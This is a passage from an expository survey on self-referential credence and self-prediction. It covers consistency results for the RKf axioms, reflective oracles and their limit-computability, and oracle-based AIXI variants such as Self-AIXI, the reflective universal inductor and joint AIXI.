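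RKf requires no introspection, and most ways of adding some lead to a contradiction. Besides the axiom that the agent is certain of her certainties, the following are inconsistent with RKf:

- if Pr(φ) < 1, the agent is certain that Pr(φ) < 1;
- if the agent is certain that Pr(φ) < 1, then Pr(φ) < 1;
- every sentence that the theory proves has credence 1;
- on the supposition that her credence in φ is r, the agent's credence in φ is r.

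The third is surprising, because Necessitation already gives each theorem credence 1. But a theory that included the general principle that every provable sentence has credence 1 could prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Let φ be equivalent to "φ is provable, but Pr(φ) is not 1". The principle implies that φ is false, so by Necessitation "not φ" has credence 1 and φ has credence 0. By the principle again, φ is not provable. A theory that proves some sentence unprovable also proves its own consistency, since an inconsistent theory proves everything.

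The fourth is van Fraassen's reflection principle applied to the agent's present credences instead of her future ones, a version he considered uncontroversial. The proof uses a sentence G that is equivalent to Pr(G) < 1.

1. Suppose the agent gives positive credence to Pr(G) = 1. By the principle, her credence in G on that supposition is 1. But Pr(G) = 1 implies that G is false, so it is also 0. Hence she gives credence 0 to Pr(G) = 1.
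2. Pr(G) = 1 is equivalent to "not G", so her credence in "not G" is 0 and her credence in G is 1.
3. We have now proved that Pr(G) = 1. By Necessitation, she is certain that Pr(G) = 1, which contradicts step 1. ∎

Step 3 assumes that the agent is certain of everything we prove with the added principle. Cieśliński and colleagues stress this assumption for the axiom that she is certain of her own certainties. Their proof shows that the agent can't have this as an axiom, but leaves open whether it is true of her. The results therefore limit what an agent can believe about herself more than they limit what she can be like.

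The agent can consistently accept one introspective principle: if she is certain that Pr(φ) = 1, then Pr(φ) = 1. The proof uses a model in which credences take only the values 0, 1/2 and 1.

Gaifman's condition makes the theory much stronger. RKσ is consistent and its purely mathematical theorems are true, but it is ω-inconsistent, by an adaptation of McGee's argument. It proves at least as much arithmetic as a system that builds up sets of numbers through a series of finite levels, each defined from the ones below. RKf proves no mathematics beyond its background theory, and it has an interpretation in the ordinary natural numbers.

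Cieśliński and colleagues regard ω-inconsistency as "almost as bad as full inconsistency" and recommend RKf. Of the six demands, RKf gives up exact introspection and Gaifman's condition for sentences about credence. It also gives up computability, because it requires the agent to be right about all of mathematics. They suggest that Gaifman's condition might be safe if credences were limited to sentences grounded in other facts. β would then have no credence, just as some sets are too irregular to have a size. This would bring their approach closer to Kripke's.

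RKf can be criticized for requiring too little. Cieśliński and colleagues interpret it in the ordinary natural numbers by running a revision sequence, keeping the sentences that are true from some stage on, and extending them to a complete consistent collection. Sentences in the collection get credence 1 and all others get 0. No agent with only these two credences satisfies approximate reflection, so RKf permits an agent to be badly wrong about her own credence in β. But Cieśliński and colleagues present RKf as a neutral background for testing disputed principles, not as a full account of rational belief, and its weakness is an advantage for that purpose.

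They also use it to test van Fraassen's principle about future credences. Suppose an agent expects no new evidence before tomorrow, and her credences will in fact stay the same. If she accepts both RKf and the principle, she can't be certain that they will. Such certainty would turn deference to her future credences into deference to her present ones, which the proof about G shows to be inconsistent with RKf.

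## Reflective oracles: self-prediction with randomised answers

The agents in the last two sections had beliefs about sentences, but an agent could instead try to predict what a program will do, including the program that produces its own actions. Running the program doesn't always give an answer. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs that have each other's code. If each runs the other to find out what it will choose, neither ever finishes, because each run includes a run of the original program, and so on. Perfect prediction by some other method wouldn't work either, because whichever player was about to lose would switch.

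*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this problem with an oracle, an imaginary device that a program can consult while it runs. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle, and it sometimes has to answer at random. The best-known kind of oracle, a halting oracle, reports whether an ordinary program ever stops, but it cannot in general predict programs that themselves consult a halting oracle.

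### The definition

Consider programs that output 0 or 1, and that may toss coins and consult the oracle. A question consists of a program M and a rational number p between 0 and 1, and it asks whether M outputs 1 with a chance greater than p. The oracle is reflective if, for every p and every program M that is certain to finish,

- it answers 1, for "yes", whenever M outputs 1 with a chance above p;
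- it answers 0, for "no", whenever that chance is below p.

If the chance is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any bias. Repeated questions get independent answers. The chance that M outputs 1 depends on M's coin tosses and on any random answers it receives, so changing the oracle's answers can change the chances it is asked about. It is therefore not obvious that any oracle fits the definition.

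A program can use these yes-or-no answers to find a probability to any precision. It asks whether the probability is above 1/2, then, depending on the answer, whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on, halving the range each time. Ten questions narrow the range to less than a thousandth. If a threshold equals the exact probability, the oracle may answer either way, but later answers still narrow the range towards that threshold. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) prove in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that this works for every program. A program with a reflective oracle therefore always has a bound on its error, which successive guesses at a limit-computable credence don't provide.

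### The program that does the opposite

Stephen Kleene proved that a program can obtain its own code, a result that plays the same role for programs as the diagonal lemma does for sentences. So there is a program D that queries the oracle on whether D outputs 1 with a chance above 0.5, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with a chance of q, D outputs 1 with a chance of 1 − q.

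1. Suppose 1 − q is above 0.5. The oracle must then answer 1, so q = 1 and 1 − q = 0, which is a contradiction.
2. Suppose 1 − q is below 0.5. The oracle must then answer 0, so q = 0 and 1 − q = 1, which is again a contradiction.
3. So 1 − q is exactly 0.5. The definition allows any answer in this case, and the only one that gives this value is a fair coin toss, with q = 0.5. ∎

If D asks about a threshold of 0.3 instead, the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.7, and D outputs 1 with probability 0.3. Approximate reflection gave the same numbers for the belief liar with threshold 0.3, but here the oracle's random answer replaces the agent's uncertainty about which side of the threshold its belief is on.

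D always does the opposite of the answer it receives, but the answer isn't wrong, because the question is about the probability, before the oracle answers, that D will output 1. That probability is 0.5 whichever answer comes. Foster and Vohra's random forecasts worked only if the opponent could not see the draw, whereas D sees it and acts against it. The drawback is that the oracle doesn't help predict D on a particular occasion, while anyone who saw its answer could do better than 0.5.

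A program might also try to detect the oracle's randomising by asking it twice whether the program's own chance of outputting 1 is above 0.5. If the answers differ, that chance must be exactly 0.5, because the oracle randomises only in that case. Suppose the program outputs 0 if both answers are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. If q is the chance that the oracle answers 1, the program outputs 1 with a chance of 1 − q². By the same reasoning as before, this must equal 0.5, so q is about 0.71. The oracle is still consistent, but it uses a biased coin instead of a fair one. A program can therefore learn its exact chance this way only when the two answers happen to differ.

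### Why a reflective oracle exists

Fallenstein and colleagues prove existence with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which also gave Christiano and colleagues their agent with approximate reflection.

1. Describe a candidate by two lists. One gives, for each question, the chance that the oracle answers 1. The other gives, for each program, a number meant to be the chance that it outputs 1. A program that is partway through its run counts as a separate program.
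2. Assign to each candidate a set of corrections. In a correction, the oracle answers 1 for certain if the candidate's number for the program is above the threshold, and 0 for certain if it is below. If they are equal, any chance is allowed.
3. A correction also recalculates each program's number from its next step. If the program tosses a fair coin, the new number is the average of the candidate's numbers for the two states that may follow. If it consults the oracle, the average is weighted by the chances of the two answers. If it stops, the number is its output.
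4. Kakutani's theorem applies for the same reasons as before, since step 2 imposes a fixed answer only where an inequality is strict. So some candidate is one of its own corrections.
5. Following each program step by step shows that this candidate's numbers are the true chances for all programs that are certain to finish. Its oracle is therefore reflective. ∎

The fixed point also assigns probabilities to the outputs of programs that may run forever. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle treats M as if it were certain to finish and divides the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs in an arbitrary proportion, so the probability it assigns to output 1 can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5. This is convenient for a Bayesian agent, whose probabilities must add up to 1.

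However, it can also make the oracle confidently wrong. Let H be a program that asks the oracle, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, whether H outputs 1 with probability above 1 − 1/n. H outputs 1 and stops as soon as it gets the answer 0. If the oracle's number for H were below 1, it would also be below 1 − 1/n for some n, so H would be certain to get the answer 0 eventually and output 1. The number would then have to be 1, which is a contradiction. The oracle must therefore treat H as certain to output 1, but then every answer is 1 and H runs forever without outputting anything. The agent with approximate reflection made a similar error about the sentence G. A reflective oracle makes such errors only about programs that may never finish.

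### An oracle that a program can approach

The fixed-point argument doesn't show how to find the oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proves that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. The search uses partial oracles, which cover only the first k questions on a list and give each answer a probability that is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ.

1. To test a partial oracle, run the programs in its k questions for k steps, and abandon any run that takes longer or asks a question not yet covered. This gives a lower bound on the chance of each output.
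2. Reject the partial oracle if these bounds already require an answer that it doesn't give. For example, it fails if a program has output 1 with a chance above p but the oracle doesn't answer 1 for certain.
3. If it passes, extend it to one more question on a finer grid, and test the result. If every extension fails, go back a level and try another.

Each partial oracle has only finitely many extensions, so the search can backtrack to any level only finitely often. It always has a candidate left to try, because rounding a reflective oracle gives partial oracles that pass every test. The answers to each question therefore converge, and the limits together form a reflective oracle.

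No program can compute a reflective oracle. Suppose a program could estimate, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle answers 1 to any given question. Let D′ run this program on the question of whether D′ outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then output 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. D′ tosses no coins and never queries the oracle, so its output is fixed and the oracle must answer the question correctly with certainty. The probability that the oracle answers 1 is therefore 0 or 1, and an estimate within 1/3 is enough to tell which. But D′ then outputs the opposite of the correct answer, which is a contradiction. D led to no contradiction because it received only one random answer, whereas D′ can estimate the probability of that answer. Leike and colleagues use the same argument to prove that no single method can turn every reflective oracle into a halting oracle.

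### Agents among their own hypotheses

Since AIXI gives zero credence to any world that contains another AIXI, Leike and colleagues change the set of worlds it considers. They fix a reflective oracle and take as hypotheses all the environments that programs with access to it can generate. The agent predicts its next observation by averaging the predictions of these hypotheses, weighted by its current credence in each. The programs' probabilities may not add up to 1, but the oracle assigns the missing probability as described above. A program with access to the oracle can also compute this average, so the agent's own method of prediction is one of its hypotheses.

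The agent can also choose its actions with a single oracle query. Suppose it expects a reward of 0.8 from action 0 and 0.6 from action 1. In Fallenstein and colleagues' method, it describes a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.6 − 0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.4, and queries the oracle on whether this probability is above 0.5. The oracle returns 0, so the agent takes action 0. If the two rewards were equal, the probability would be exactly 0.5, and the oracle could answer at random. The whole agent is therefore a program with access to the oracle, and its prior gives positive credence to a world that contains it and others like it. In Matching Pennies, two such agents each play heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle.

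Economists call this property a grain of truth, meaning that each agent gives some initial credence to what the others actually do. Wyeth and colleagues, including two of the three researchers behind the 2016 result, later wrote that the earlier work had not correctly stated and proved the property in the form economists wanted. They supplied a new proof.

They also apply the construction to an agent's beliefs about itself. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is uncertain about both its environment and its own policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. It predicts its future actions instead of planning them. At each step it chooses the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that its later actions will follow a self-model ζ. This self-model is meant to dominate every policy in some class, which means that for each policy π in the class, there is a positive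 number c such that ζ gives every sequence of actions at least c times the probability that π gives it.

Catt and colleagues assumed that the agent's own policy belongs to this class, but did not construct a class that contains it. Doing so is difficult because the policy depends on ζ, and ζ has to cover the policy. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the policies of programs with access to a fixed reflective oracle form such a class, because the agent can consult the oracle about ζ. If c is 1/1000 for the agent's own policy, then however long the agent acts, ζ gives its actual sequence of actions at least a thousandth of the probability that the policy gives them. The agent cannot keep making large errors in predicting itself, because they would eventually break this bound. This is much weaker than exact introspection, since the agent may begin with very little idea of its own policy and learn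 about it by observing what it does.

Good self-prediction doesn't guarantee good decisions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that an agent which plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, as Self-AIXI does, may never come to choose the actions that are best by its own beliefs. The proof constructs an environment and a prior for which this happens, even though the agent's hypotheses include the truth. Experience corrects the agent's predictions about situations it reaches, but the agent may avoid a good action forever because it wrongly expects to follow that action with bad ones.

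### The reflective universal inductor

With a reflective oracle, an agent builds its predictor out of answers about individual programs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also offers an oracle that answers questions about the predictor directly. The predictor extends Ray Solomonoff's scheme, in which every program that could have generated the data is a hypothesis and simpler programs get more weight. A program whose shortest description has 20 bits gets a weight of 2⁻²⁰. Here each program generates a universe, which is the paper's term for a single sequence containing both the agent's actions and its observations.

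Let ρ be the weighted average of all these programs, which may consult an oracle under a restriction explained below. A program can ask the oracle whether ρ's probability for a next bit b after a history h is above a threshold p. The oracle must answer 1 if the probability is above p and 0 if it is below, and may randomise if the probability equals p. If the oracle follows these rules for every question, ρ is a reflective universal inductor. This definition is circular, because ρ averages over programs whose behaviour depends on answers about ρ. The paper proves that such an oracle still exists for every prior of a broad type, but leaves open whether a given prior allows more than one.

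In any universe that such a program generates, ρ's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. This includes its predictions of any agents in that universe that use ρ to make their decisions.

Unlike reflective oracles, the new oracle doesn't have to assign outputs to programs that run forever without producing another bit. These programs add nothing to ρ's probability for either bit. But all agents that use the oracle must share one prior. For each bit of output, a program must also set a maximum number of oracle queries before making the first one. Under this restriction, an agent cannot compute the best plan for an unlimited future. It can only plan a certain number of steps ahead and to within a certain error, although it can extend the horizon and reduce the error over time. The paper proves that universes containing agents of this kind are among the hypotheses.

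An agent with an ordinary reflective oracle has neither restriction, and the paper also bounds the agent's errors. If the shortest program for the true universe has 1,000 bits, the total prediction loss over all time is at most 1,000 bits. The bound covers the agent's predictions of its own actions, but it doesn't determine when the errors will occur.

### Joint AIXI, which has no oracle

An agent could also predict its own actions without an oracle. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* analyses joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's original scheme to its whole history of actions and observations, using only hypotheses that cannot consult an oracle. It chooses its actions by planning with the average of all these hypotheses, which is harder to compute than any one of them, so it may have no hypothesis that describes its own behaviour.

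The paper tests it in perhaps the simplest possible environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that digit as its reward. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct rewards so far, given the actions, tends to 0 as the history grows. For AIXI, which treats its actions as coming from outside the world, this probability always stays above some fixed positive number.

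The theorem doesn't show that Joint AIXI would fail in practice, because the proof lets an adversary choose the actions. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce such a sequence. The failure disappears if, after each action, we rescale the probabilities of the possible next observations to add up to 1. The paper proves that this rescaled version learns every deterministic environment of this kind, even if an adversary chooses the actions. So in the long run, the original version's missing probability goes to the possibility that the history stops and no reward comes, not to the wrong reward.

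So the result doesn't show that an agent needs an oracle to learn about its surroundings, though the question remains open for environments that involve chance. The oracle has a clearer advantage when the agent predicts its own actions. An agent with a reflective oracle has its own policy among its hypotheses, so the usual guarantees for Bayesian learning apply to these predictions too. The paper finds no useful guarantee for joint AIXI's predictions of its own actions.

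### Choosing an oracle

Many different oracles satisfy the definition. For example, suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above 0.5, then outputs the oracle's answer. A reflective oracle can answer 1 with probability 0, 0.5 or 1. Approximate reflection allows the same three values as credences in the truth-teller.

The choice of oracle matters when agents predict each other. Suppose two drivers approach each other and each has to keep left or right. Under one reflective oracle both keep left, and under another both keep right. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own, corresponds to some reflective oracle. If the drivers consult different oracles, each can be certain of what the other will do, and both can be wrong. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption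 of a shared oracle critical and find it hard to justify for real players, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture. They consider the assumption more sensible for one agent's beliefs about itself and its environment. That seems right, because a single agent can use the same oracle to predict and to act. But the theory still gives the agent no reason to prefer one oracle to another.

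Some reflective oracles are also not limit-computable, meaning that no program can produce successive guesses that converge to them. An oracle can assign any outputs to a program that never halts, so those outputs can encode an arbitrary infinite sequence of digits. An agent can therefore approximate its oracle only if that oracle is limit-computable.

### What the agent has to compute, and what it can't ask

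With such an oracle, the reflective version of AIXI is limit-computable, which nobody has shown for AIXI itself. In this respect, making the agent part of its world makes it easier to approximate. But limit-computability gives no bound on how long the approximation takes to become good. If a computer stops the search early and uses its current guesses, another program with enough time may be able to repeat the calculation, find the guess about itself and do the opposite, just as the weather contradicts the forecasts in Oakes's example. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* describes the need for unlimited computation as the main weakness of the approach.

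Even a perfect oracle answers questions about thresholds instead of giving exact probabilities. This seldom matters for prediction, since the agent can make the margin of error as small as it likes. It matters more for decisions, because the agent can't reliably detect when two actions are exactly equal in value. Leike and colleagues note that at least one best policy never randomises, but a program with access to the oracle typically can't compute it. The best policies that such a program can compute use the oracle's answers to break ties.

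The oracle also covers much less than an agent's credences in every sentence of arithmetic. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and output 0 if it finds one. If the conjecture is true, the program runs forever, and the oracle may treat it as certain to output 0. An agent that took this as evidence about the conjecture would be certain of a counterexample that doesn't exist. The oracle is guaranteed to answer correctly only about programs that are certain to finish, which leaves out most of the questions on which Gaifman's condition requires an agent to be right.
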